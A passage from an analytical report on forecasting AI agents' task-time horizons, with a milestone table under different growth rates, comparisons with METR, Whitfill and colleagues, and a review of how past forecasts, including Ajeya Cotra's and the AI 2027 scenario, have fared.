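Some public evidence supports the 1.9 figure, but the 80% depends almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR's staff, like Anthropic's, were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

### What each cause would do to a forecast

The cause of recent growth matters more for forecasting distant milestones than near ones. The table starts from a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of four hours, roughly those of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. It shows how many months its successors would take to reach each milestone if horizons keep doubling every 131 days, and if the growth rate instead halves or doubles after the first year. A working week is 40 hours, a working month 167 and a working year 2,000.

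| Milestone | Doublings needed | Steady growth | Growth halves after a year | Growth doubles after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 1.3 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| One month at 50% | 3.4 | 15 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| One year at 50% | 7.0 | 30 months | 48 months | 21 months |
| One month at 80% | 5.4 | 23 months | 34 months | 18 months |
| One year at 80% | 9.0 | 39 months | 65 months | 25 months |

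Growth might halve because compute grows more slowly, or because reinforcement learning can't be scaled up any further. It might double if AI takes over more of the research. A forecaster interested only in one-month tasks at 50% success can nearly ignore the difference, since the three forecast dates are within four months of one another. For one-year tasks at 80% success, the dates are more than three years apart.

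Whitfill and colleagues found the same pattern using OpenAI's projections, in which its compute grows at about its past rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. In their model, this slowdown delays the one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% success, and by seven years at 80% success. If extra compute also helps less and less, as their largest models suggested it might, the delays are longer. The one-week horizon, for example, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

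Those dates are based on the slower trend up to 2025. The 131-day rate in the table gives a one-month horizon at 50% success in the summer of 2027, about two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for growth without a slowdown. Choosing which past trend to extend can therefore matter as much as predicting when it will end.

METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in that conclusion. It also thinks further progress could speed up research even more, which would make growth faster than exponential for a time.

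### How forecasts have fared

Extrapolations have predicted the direction of growth correctly but have recently underestimated its speed. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra of METR made the 24-hour forecast for the end of 2026. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra called the software forecasts "much too conservative". Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 293 minutes to 24 hours takes 2.3 doublings. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 16 hours, which is about three quarters of those doublings.

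The forecast stayed close to the long-run trend, which would have been reasonable if the faster growth since 2024 had been temporary. The best guess in *METR Time Horizons* was also that it was temporary, but neither the ECI nor METR's work at Anthropic shows the expected slowdown so far. Expectations about AI's help with research were also low. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up.

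One year of errors in the same direction doesn't show that forecasters should always choose the faster trend. They all missed the same change, so their errors count as roughly one mistake. Measurement error may also have inflated the newest models' horizons, since METR's later corrections lowered them more than those of older models.

The *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record for a different reason. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI research there doubled in speed several months earlier than the scenario predicted. But by Naam's comparison with OpenAI's task data, the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real tasks that agents can complete reliably. The scenario treated longer tasks and faster research as parts of one process, but at Anthropic research sped up while people still directed most of the work. Naam notes that the AI Futures Project's later updates still predict a singularity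 fairly soon.
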